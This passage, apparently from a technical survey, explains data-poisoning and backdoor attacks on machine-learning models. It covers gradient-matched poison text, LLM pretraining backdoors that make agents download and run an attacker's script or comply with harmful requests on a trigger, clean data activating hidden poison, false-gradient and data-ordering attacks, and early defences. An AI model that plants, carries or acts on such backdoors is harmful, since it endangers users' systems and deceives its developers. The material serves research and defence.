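An attacker can also use the gradient to choose replacement tokens. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, did this to make a model classify as positive any sentence containing the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". The poisoned examples could not contain that title.

They began with negative sentences about the film, labelled positive. For each one, they used MetaPoison's approach with a single simulated training step. This gave the gradient, with respect to the poison's embeddings, of the loss on other sentences about the film labelled positive. If g is this gradient at one position, replacing the old token with a new one changes the loss by approximately

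g · (new embedding − old embedding)

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, g is (−2, 1) and the old token is at (0, 0). A new token at (1, 0) has an estimated effect of −2 and one at (1, 1) has an estimated effect of −1, so the attacker picks the first. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the old token and the new one, which is reasonable for a tiny change in a pixel but much less accurate when one word replaces another.

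The attack kept replacing tokens until none from the title remained. In one poisoned sentence, "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice" replaced the title before "is a big fat waste of time".

Fifty such examples among about 67,000 made the classifier mislabel 49% of negative test sentences about the film. Fifty examples that named the film raised this to 100%. The attack was weaker on a language model fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the text it generated about the "Apple iPhone" was negative. For machine translation, Wallace and colleagues had to let the poison examples contain one word from the trigger phrase.

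### A secret response that is missing from the training data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The aim is to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone else has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short, random secret response, then adds text to the dataset that will teach a model to give this response to this prompt, without including the full secret sequence.

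The owner first pretrains a surrogate and computes the gradient that would teach it the secret. The poison is text whose own training gradient has the highest possible cosine with that gradient. To search for it, Bouaziz and colleagues temporarily replaced tokens with mixtures of tokens:

1. Give each position in the poison a score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Add random noise to the scores and convert them into proportions that sum to 1.
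3. Feed the surrogate the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by these proportions.
4. Compute the cosine and adjust the scores to raise it.
5. After 200 rounds, draw a real token for each position according to the final proportions.

During the search, one position in the text might be 70% "coffee" and 30% "tea", with an embedding between the two. These proportions can change gradually, so ordinary gradient methods can adjust them. This technique, called Gumbel-Softmax, tends to produce mixtures dominated by one token, so the gradient changes less when real tokens replace the mixtures.

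In the main test, the researchers chose four secrets with one-token responses and made 32 passages of 512 tokens for each. They repeated the passages to fill 0.003% of the training text, about 150,000 of 5 billion tokens. They then trained a new 360-million-parameter model from different starting values.

To check a suspect model, the owner needs to see only its most likely next tokens. If the model never trained on the poison, a random token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among its top 20 predictions. The chance that all four responses would be there is

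(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

The test gave p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁴, where the p-value is the chance of doing at least this well without the poison. This is strong evidence that a model was trained on the data, but it comes from only four tokens. The test does not measure how reliably the model gives the secret response.

Longer responses gave even smaller p-values. With four responses of five tokens each, the p-value for a model with 1.4 billion parameters was 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models were easier to poison, and larger surrogates made more effective poison. On a victim with 135 million parameters, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁴ when the surrogate was the same size and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ when it had 1.4 billion parameters. One secret still had a clear effect when the poison was only 0.001% of the text, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

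The data did not contain the complete secret, but it did contain parts of it. The example of poison printed in the paper includes several of the secret's tokens, among them its final pair, "Hop Walter". But shared tokens alone do not explain the result. When the researchers planted pairs of prompt and response tokens in random text, the lowest p-value they got was 10⁻⁴.

The poison is also easy to find because it reads as gibberish. A standard quality classifier rated every poisoned passage as low quality, so a developer who filters pretraining text would probably remove them all. The owner must also know the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, because the researchers did not test whether the poison works with a different one.

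### Rewarding a text generator

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, published in April 2026, introduces Dataset Policy Gradients, a method that produces readable text and needs no derivative with respect to tokens. Each training text gets a weight, fixed at 1, that multiplies its loss. Unlike a token, a weight can change by a small amount, so it has a metagradient, which shows whether giving the text slightly more influence would have helped reach the goal.

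The researchers used these numbers to train a second language model, the generator:

1. The generator paraphrases a large batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. A fresh copy of the target model trains on the paraphrases.
3. The metagradient of each paraphrase's weight becomes its reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write high-reward text.

The cycle then repeats with new paraphrases. Metagradients make it practical to learn from each run because they give a reward for every text, whereas scoring the target model after training would give only one reward for the whole dataset.

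The researchers tested how precise this control could be with unusual goals, such as drawing a QR code in the output weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They picked a block of 21 by 21 weights and read each one as black or white according to whether training had raised or lowered it. The generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases in each of 200 rounds. After the last round, 96 steps of ordinary training on its text produced a code that a phone could scan.

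In smaller tests, training on the generator's text made a block of 42 weights form the shape of the number 67 and reduced the overall size of the output weights. The paraphrases used to form the 67 still looked like normal Wikipedia text. In other tests, the generator began writing in German when the goal was for the newer model Llama 3.2 to predict German text better, although its instructions and the articles were in English. With another goal, it learned to write a particular 32-character code that nobody had shown it.

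These results depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Adam worked in all the tests, while plain gradient descent failed. For one step of plain gradient descent, the reward of text i is

−η × (∇Φ · gᵢ)

where Φ is the measure the attacker wants to increase, gᵢ is the text's gradient and η is the learning rate. This is the dot product that gradient matching uses, without the division by the gradients' lengths. Adam also rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If two parameters have gradients of 10 and 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far, while Adam's first step moves both by about the same amount. A reward that ignores this can favour the wrong text. Rewards computed with plain gradient descent failed even when the researchers later used Adam to train the target.

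All the text in these training runs came from the generator, so the poisoned share was 100%. The experiments show how precisely training text can control a model, but they didn't test the effect of mixing a small amount of such text into clean documents.

### How little plain poison can be enough

An attacker can skip this calculation and write the desired behaviour into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents this takes. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, generally giving larger models more clean text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

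The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

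Clean documents may do little to counteract a backdoor, because they do not contain the trigger and so produce little gradient against the planted response. This may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the thresholds for target parameters, which are ratios of poisoned to clean data. Another possible reason, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example.

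The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and packing the same number of examples into fewer batches leaves fewer of those steps.

Plain poison also worked in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

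Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more documents. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the rest of a realistic training process.

### Surviving clean post-training

Before release, developers put a pretrained model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example conversations and often reinforcement learning. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "persistence" to mean how well poison keeps its effect through further training and other new conditions.

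In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted behaviour persists in agents that write commands for a computer to run. The behaviour was writing a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. In the main tests they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, and they used only clean data for post-training.

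One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a victim's own request. Another language model wrote the poisoned documents, and the attack involved no gradient calculations.

The researchers drew 32 responses from the agent for each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main measure, Pass@32, counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contains the attacker's command. Pass@1 is the share of all responses that contain it. The table gives both after post-training, averaged over three training runs.

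| Trigger | Model size (billions of parameters) | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path | 0.6 | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets many tries and needs only one success. Pass@1, which was much lower at 1.8%, is more relevant to a single encounter with the trigger. The attack's success also depended on the prompt. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, 32 tries would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes came from a minority of prompts.

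Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage and 92.7% at the end. It had averaged 30.2% after pretraining, apparently because the model had not yet learned the conversation format. Without a trigger, at most 0.06% of responses contained the command.

The results in the table come from poison documents that state the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change. Poison made of sample conversations in which an assistant follows the rule was much less effective, with a Pass@32 of 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned response more easily than they overwrite a learned fact.

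Smaller amounts of poison had much weaker effects. With the rare string and the largest model, Pass@32 was 20.0% in a training run with 0.1% poison and 1.4% in another with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. A few hundred documents may be enough to plant gibberish, but this more complex behaviour remained rare even with ten times as many.

The attack grew stronger with model size, although with the file-path trigger, success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model varied from 24% to 84% between runs. In contrast, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the effect of poison that shifted their preference between two named entities. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a trigger that the clean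 data never contains. The two studies also used different model sizes and measures, so they don't establish a general rule about size.

### When clean data activates the poison

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. Another copy of the same model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It still answered in English when prompts contained other names.

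Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poison alone for as many steps produced no German. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions.

They propose a simple regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German. Fine-tuning favours the smallest change to the model, which is to link German to number requests, a change that has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean number lists produce gradients against that link, leaving the name as the best predictor. In their model, the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

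L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With 5,000 poisoned examples, a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, the formula gives 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and the result stays at 3%. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the fit with the German result only weakly supports the explanation.

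Clean data also activated other kinds of poison. After fine-tuning on 600 examples that gave old-fashioned bird names to a user called Michael, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 clean examples that gave other users modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

Another test used training answers that cheat on how a task is scored, together with an instruction that asked for such cheating. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given the same instruction. The rate was 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean.

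The optimiser mattered here too, as the German trait never appeared with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam. These experiments fine-tuned two fairly small language models, mostly by training a small set of added parameters, so it is unclear whether clean data would have the same effect in pretraining. For fine-tuning, they show that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by itself can miss a backdoor that appears once the dataset is combined with other data.

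### Which goals need optimised text

An attacker who can write both the trigger and the desired response into the data has little reason to calculate gradients. When Bouaziz and colleagues inserted their secret sequences directly into the training text, models learned them better than they did from the optimised passages. Direct insertion also requires no surrogate model and no knowledge of the victim's tokenizer.

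Optimised text is more useful when the behaviour must not appear in the data. For example, a dataset owner may worry that a developer will stop the model from repeating passages it has memorised. But the number lists of Clarke and colleagues also hid the behaviour, and making them took only an instruction to a model. Such lists can pass on only traits that a model can already display, and earlier research found that they work only when the model that writes them and the model trained on them start from the same parameters.

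Some goals seem to require optimisation. Nobody knows how to write documents by hand that will produce a QR code in a model's weights. Raising a model's loss on chosen text is also difficult, because training on a text normally lowers the loss on it. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to make training examples whose ordinary gradients imitate gradient ascent, which raises the loss.

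Experiments with optimised text have used smaller models than experiments with plain poison. The largest model that Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained on optimised text had 1.4 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the largest that Souly and colleagues poisoned with plain documents.

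## Attacks before, during and after training compared

All the attacks described so far alter the training data before training begins. An attacker who cannot do that may still be able to interfere during training or alter the finished model's inputs.

### Changing an input or changing the model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered after training so that a fixed model gets it wrong. Researchers call this kind of attack evasion. It can be written in the same form as poisoning:

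Evasion: choose x′ within ε of x to maximize ℓ(x′, y; θ)

Poisoning: choose P to maximize L_val(θ*(P)), where θ*(P) is the result of training on the clean data and P

In an evasion attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters θ or substitutes those of a surrogate model. The attacker then needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which takes about as much computation as one training step. In a poisoning attack, θ doesn't exist yet and will depend on the poisoned data P.

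The linear classifier from the section on gradient matching, with θ = (2, −1.5), correctly classifies a class B point at (1, 2), which has a score of −1. The derivative of the point's loss with respect to the input is 0.27 × θ, or (0.54, −0.40), so an evasion attacker raises the first feature and lowers the second. Changing each by 0.3 moves the point to (1.3, 1.7), where the score is 0.05 and the classifier assigns it to class A.

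A poisoner has to leave the point at (1, 2) unchanged and change θ instead. In the earlier example, the poisoner altered a class A training example by 0.5 in each feature and waited for two steps of training on it. Choosing that alteration requires the mixed second derivative, M in the earlier formulas, which measures how the example's gradient changes with its features. Gradient matching and gradient canceling use M at one fixed θ, while exact methods also follow its effect through the rest of training. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason that poisoning attacks are harder to derive than evasion attacks in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*.

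| | Adversarial example | Backdoor | Other poison made in advance | Interference during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Model inputs | Training data and, later, model inputs | Training data | Gradients, data or data order, usually at every step |
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before training and again at use | Before training | Throughout training |
| What the attacker must predict | The model's response to one input | Whether training will link the trigger to the response | The whole course of training | The effect of the next step |
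| How long the effect lasts | One input at a time | Until retraining or repair removes it | Until retraining or repair removes it | Until retraining or repair removes it |
| Which inputs it affects | Those the attacker alters | Any that contain the trigger | A few chosen inputs, or all of them | Depends on the goal |
| What a defender could notice | The altered input | Odd training examples or the trigger | Odd training examples, or lower accuracy | Odd gradients, or training that stalls |

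Evasion leaves the model unchanged, but *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* points out that poisoning can affect every parameter and every later prediction.

Geiping and colleagues describe backdoors as an intermediary between data poisoning and evasion attacks, because they require changes to both the training data and the later inputs. An evasion attacker usually computes a new alteration for each input, while someone with a working backdoor adds the same patch or word every time, without any calculation.

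### Why attacks on one model work on another

Poisoners and evasion attackers often have to work with a surrogate for the victim's model. Demontis and colleagues found that the same three factors determine whether either kind of attack transfers to the victim's model.

Two of them follow from a short calculation. Suppose an attacker moves an input a small distance d in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. The victim's loss then rises by approximately

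d × ‖∇ₓℓ‖ × cos α

where ∇ₓℓ is the derivative of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and α is the angle between that derivative and the surrogate's. The attack therefore works best on a victim whose loss is very sensitive to its input, and with a surrogate whose derivatives point the same way as the victim's. For a poisoning attack, the derivative is taken with respect to the poison, through the trained model.

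In the linear example, an attacker who knows θ can raise the score from −1 to 0 by moving the point a distance of 0.4. An attacker who instead uses a surrogate with parameters (2, 0) has to move the point 0.5, because the cosine between the surrogate's parameters and θ is 0.8.

The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies with the data it was trained on. A very flexible surrogate has a loss surface with many local maxima, and the attacker may end at one that the victim's surface lacks. Simpler surrogates usually worked better for this reason.

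Demontis and colleagues confirmed the pattern on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, with models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. Their poisoning tests covered only indiscriminate attacks on two-class classifiers. The results suggest that making a model less sensitive to its inputs, for instance with stronger regularization, may give some protection against both kinds of attack.

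### Adversarial examples as training data

Adversarial examples can also serve as poison, and crafting them does not require differentiating through training. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and fixed its parameters. They then altered every training image to raise that network's loss, kept the original labels, and trained new networks on the altered images.

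With a perturbation bound of 8, the poison lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images from 94.6% to 6.3%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise within the same bound lowered it only to 90.5%, and error-minimizing noise, a method for making images unlearnable, lowered it to 19.9%. On four other architectures, the poison lowered accuracy to between 6% and 11%.

Fowl and colleagues tested whether the altered images work as poison because they contain real features of the wrong class, rather than simply because they look unlike natural images to a network. They gave each altered image the wrong label that the first network had assigned to it, then trained new networks on these images and labels. The new networks did almost as well as networks trained on clean images. An adversarial picture of a dog that a network classifies as a cat therefore seems to contain features that are useful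 for recognizing cats. When it is labelled "dog", it affects training much like a mislabelled picture of a cat, although a person sees nothing wrong.

The attack's strength also depends on which wrong class the images move towards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, poisoning with ordinary adversarial examples with a bound of 4 lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 45.1%. When Fowl and colleagues pushed all the images of each class towards one chosen other class, accuracy fell to 3.6%. They suggest that ordinary adversarial examples drift towards a small number of classes, so their added features carry little information about the label and the network does not rely on them.

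Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples, but the victim computes new ones at every step, so the model learns to ignore small changes in general. A model trained on fixed poison learns only to fit one particular set of changes.

These large effects require the attacker to alter the whole training set. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned only part of it, the model performed about as well as one trained on only the clean images.

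### The disadvantage of moving first

Some people use poison of this kind to protect their privacy. With tools such as Fawkes and LowKey, they slightly alter their photographs before posting them, so that a facial recognition system trained on the altered photographs will fail to recognize their faces in new, unaltered ones. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no such tool can work for long.

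They argue that the owner of a photograph has to commit first, because the owner can't change the alteration once a company has copied the photograph, while the company can change its training method at any time. The alteration therefore has to defeat every later model, and the company needs only one model that resists it. A new version of the tool can't protect photographs the company has already copied, which remain useful for years because faces change slowly. In evasion, the developer commits first by releasing a model, and the attacker then designs inputs against it.

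Researchers tested two ways for a facial recognition company to take advantage of acting after users have altered their photographs. The first is to train on the output of the same tools those users rely on. Fawkes and LowKey were available to anyone, so the researchers used them to alter copies of public photographs, then trained a model to treat both versions of a face alike. Before this training, the model failed to recognize protected users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it recognized them as well as it did the average user. A separate detector trained on the tools' output identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

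The second way is to wait for better models. People had downloaded the first version of Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021, but it substantially raised the error of only one of the models tested, the surrogate used to build it. An updated version worked on several models but not on a newer one called MagFace. Switching to the updated version did not restore earlier users' protection. When half of a person's photographs had been processed with the old version and half with the new one, the error was 6%, even on a model that the new version alone defeated completely.

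The evidence that waiting for newer models defeats the alterations is weaker than the evidence for adapting. MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and the model that defeated LowKey was built on a system released in the same month as LowKey. Those results show that the alterations fail on unfamiliar models, which need not be newer. In a more direct test of the effect of time, the researchers made adversarial examples against leading image classifiers from 2015 and tried them on models from later years. The examples worked well on models from the same period but hardly at all on recent ones.

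The argument also depends on several features of facial recognition that many other poisoning attacks lack:

- The company keeps retraining. If a developer trains a model once and uses it for years, the poison has to work only on that model.
- The company can obtain the tool. An attacker who works in secret gives the developer nothing to train against, and the developer may not know that there is anything to look for.
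- The user needs lasting protection. An attacker who wants one piece of luggage to pass a scanner needs to succeed only once.
- The alteration exploits the quirks of current models. A plain backdoor teaches a rule that any capable model can learn, so a better model may not resist it. In the tests by Hu, Hu and colleagues on agents that write computer commands, larger models learned the backdoor more reliably.

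### Sending false gradients

An attacker who can act during training can decide what to do as training proceeds, instead of committing in advance. The clearest case is distributed learning (which includes federated learning), where a dishonest participant can send the server an invented gradient. Researchers call a participant who may send anything "Byzantine".

Suppose each of the ten points at x = 1 and y = 1 is on a different phone. At θ = 0, every phone should send a gradient of −1. If one phone sends 19, the average becomes +1, and a step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves θ to −0.5 instead of 0.5. When the server takes a plain average, a single dishonest participant can produce any step this way.

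In Farhadkhani and colleagues' counter-gradient attack, the participant doesn't even need to see the others' gradients. The server sends out the shared model after every step, so the attacker can work out what the others sent last time from how the model moved. Assuming they will send about the same again, the attacker reports

(current model − target model) / η − (estimated sum of the others' gradients)

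If the estimate is right, the next step lands exactly on the target. The researchers proved that the shared model converges to the target if the loss is smooth and convex, the learning rate is small enough, and a common method is used to link the shared model to each user's personal one.

False gradients give the attacker a lot of control, but they can also look suspicious. A participant with false data can do every calculation honestly and even prove having done so. Poisoned data can do nothing that false gradients could not, since an attacker can always compute the data's gradients and send those. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that people may be tempted to conclude that neither threat is very serious, because the stronger attack is hard to carry out and the easier one is weak.

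The equivalence theorem rules out that conclusion for convex losses. Its proof turns false gradients into data in two stages:

1. If the false gradients settle down to a fixed value, there is a false personal model that would lead an honest participant to send almost the same gradient.
2. The attacker labels a large number of random inputs with that model's answers. The theorem assumes that the system learns accurately from anyone who supplies enough consistent data, so it learns the false model.

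A phone that sends a gradient of 18 at every step brings θ to −1, where the nine honest gradients of −2 cancel it. A phone that honestly computes its gradient on the false point x = 1, y = −19 also brings θ to −1, because that point's gradient there is also 18.

In linear regression, one false point is always enough to steer the model, but its features have to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can instead use many points of ordinary size. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried to make a model of handwritten digits read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. Their attack was effective with 2,000 fabricated images against 60,000 honest ones.

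Because of this equivalence, limits on defences against false gradients also apply to defences against false data. If 10 of 100 users are dishonest, no training method can guarantee that the distance between the shared model and the average of the honest users' models will be less than one ninth of the largest distance between any two honest users' models. The more honest users disagree, the harder it is to tell a false dataset from an honest one.

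The theorem does not cover deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its outputs, so no amount of data can lead training to one particular set of parameters. The theorem does apply to a linear last layer on top of a frozen network, if the attacker can create inputs with the required features.

### Turning false gradients into images

Bouaziz and colleagues tested what happens with full networks. They used gradient inversion, a technique that other researchers had developed to reconstruct private training data from the gradients that users share. Their attacker sees the current parameters and has some extra data of the same kind as the victim's. At every training step, the attacker:

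1. computes a harmful gradient,
2. adjusts a few images until their average gradient is as close to it as possible, keeping every pixel value valid, and
3. adds the images to the batch.

In a privacy attack, a solution exists because some image must have produced the gradient. A harmful gradient did not come from an image, so there may be no image that matches it well.

The most effective harmful gradient came from an existing method called Little is Enough. It starts from the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's standard deviation. For example, if the clean gradients for one parameter average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation gives −0.4. Many clean gradients are that far from the average, but this one has the opposite sign from the average.

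The attack targeted a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. With plain gradient descent and 1% poison in every batch, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in three of four training runs. Bouaziz and colleagues call this a worst-case attack and the first of its kind on neural networks using data alone.

The images did much less harm to a network trained with Adam, which rescales each step. With 1% poison, the network's best accuracy was 66.3% instead of 67.1%. With 20%, it was 62.1%, and the network took 22 epochs instead of four to reach it. When the harmful gradients were sent directly, accuracy fell to about 10% with either optimiser, even at 1%. Images that had to stay close to real photographs were also less effective than arbitrary valid images.

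### Why this does not carry over to poison made in advance

The 1% figure applies to each batch, and the attacker makes new images for every batch. Over 50 epochs, these images would add up to about half the size of the clean training set, so an attacker who had to add them all to the dataset before training would need a poison ratio of about 50%.

Even then, the images would not have the same effect, because each one produces the harmful gradient only at the parameters the attacker made it for. The attacker in this experiment also saw how the model responded to each batch and could correct the next one, which a poisoner who finishes before training starts cannot do.

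This problem doesn't arise in the convex theorem because the theorem covers gradients that converge. Near the end of training, the attacker sends nearly the same gradient at every step, and a fixed dataset can also produce that gradient. The networks that broke down never converged, so there was no final gradient for a fixed dataset to reproduce. Bouaziz and colleagues leave to future work the case of attackers who can make poison only a limited number of times.

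*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient inversion to make poison before training. The attack targets a weakness of rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, no gradient passes through it and it may never recover. The researchers put a local model into a harmful state of this kind and made images whose gradients matched those that training would produce in that state. They then added the images to a new network's training data, which was shuffled as usual.

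Adding 200 such images to 60,000 handwritten digits left accuracy at about 86–88% after five epochs in most of the tests, compared with 96% without poison. The drop is about one digit's share of the test set, so the network may have stopped recognizing one digit. In some tests the network recovered almost completely, including both tests with 2,000 added images spread over all ten digits. The researchers ran each test only once. Fixed poison can evidently do harm out of proportion to its amount, but the network remained far more accurate than guessing.

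### Changing only the labels

An attacker with access during training can do damage by changing only the labels of training images. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) study an attacker who controls some of the examples in each batch and may change a limited number of their labels. Attackers have also long flipped labels before training. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such attacks leave no strange marks on the inputs, though the labels are wrong.

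At each step, the attacker tries to make the batch's gradient point as far as possible from the clean one. In logistic regression with several classes, this problem has a simple exact solution. The clean gradient has one row of numbers for each class. For each picture, the attacker multiplies every row by the picture's features and adds up the products, which gives one score per class. Relabelling the picture as the class with the highest score does the most harm, and the gain is that score minus the true class's score. If a picture of a cat scores −0.3 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck", the attacker relabels it "dog" for a gain of 0.5. The attacker ranks the pictures by gain and relabels them in that order until the budget runs out.

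El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this choice is the best possible for a single step when the server averages gradients, but it may not be best over a whole run. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, flips chosen this way lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. For a fixed number of flips, having more pictures to choose from helped the attacker. For example, changing a tenth of the labels in half the data tended to do more harm than changing half the labels in a tenth of it.

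The same rule worked on a small neural network, even when the server used a median or a trimmed average to limit the effect of outliers. The damage was close to what Little is Enough caused with false gradients. The researchers suggest that real pictures with valid labels produce gradients too ordinary for these defenses to remove. However, their attacker saw the model's parameters throughout training and chose new labels in every round.

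### Changing only the order

The order of the training data also affects the result. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses two points, one at a time. Both have x = 1, but one has y = 1 and the other has y = −1. If the point with y = 1 comes first, θ moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, θ moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the later point has more influence in both cases.

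Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, give the general formula. After one pass through N batches, the parameters are approximately

θ₁ − η × (sum of all the batch gradients at θ₁) + η² × (sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j)

where gₖ is the gradient of batch k and Hⱼ is the Hessian of batch j, both at θ₁. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second is not. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second term gives exactly −0.25 or 0.25.

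Calculating the most harmful order would take too long, so the attacker trains a surrogate model on the same data and sorts the examples by that model's loss on them. One version changes only the order of whole batches, whose contents remain random. The other moves individual examples between batches, so a batch may contain only easy examples or only hard ones. The gradient of such a batch is a poor estimate of the average gradient over the whole dataset. The table gives the victim's best test accuracy over four ways of sorting.

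| Data | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Examples moved between batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78–80% | 26–31% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.6% | 51–54% | 18–31% |
| News articles | 90.9% | 90–92% | 57–89% |

For the two image datasets, the figures in the last column come from the first epoch, when the attacker was only collecting data. Once the attack began, accuracy fell to about chance in nearly every epoch. Reordering whole batches did much less harm if the batches were redrawn every epoch, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points.

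The attacker can plant a backdoor using only clean, correctly labelled images. The method resembles gradient matching, except that it selects images instead of altering them. The attacker computes the gradient of mislabelled images that contain the trigger, then draws 300 random batches of clean images and uses the one whose gradient is closest. With a trigger that covered much of the image, a CIFAR-10 network assigned the attacker's chosen label to 91% of triggered images when the attacker could see the model, and 56% when the attacker had only a surrogate. A second trigger, a set of white lines, reached only 34% and 18%, compared with about 11% for an unattacked network.

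The attacker has to control part of the training system, such as the storage software or the program that shuffles the data, so an outsider who only posts pictures on the web cannot carry out this attack. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, because the dataset is unchanged.

Even a brief attack can have a lasting effect. When Shumailov and colleagues interfered with the order of the training data in only the tenth epoch, the damage could last for more than 90 epochs. In one case, accuracy was still three points lower at epoch 100. Moving only a few examples may do much less harm. Li and colleagues put 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits first, in a calculated order, and left the rest alone. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%.

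## Defences that limit or inspect gradients

Poison acts through gradients that the training program already computes, so a defender can limit their size or use them to find suspicious examples. A defender can also alter the data to spoil the attacker's calculations, train many models on separate parts of the data, or try to repair the model after training. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on small datasets and against attackers who did not adapt to them.

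### Limiting each example's influence

Differentially private training protects people's data by limiting how much any one example can change the model, and the same limit weakens poison. At each step, the program:

1. computes the gradient gᵢ of each example in the batch,
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction (clipping), and
3. adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size b.

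update direction = (1/b) × [sum of gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

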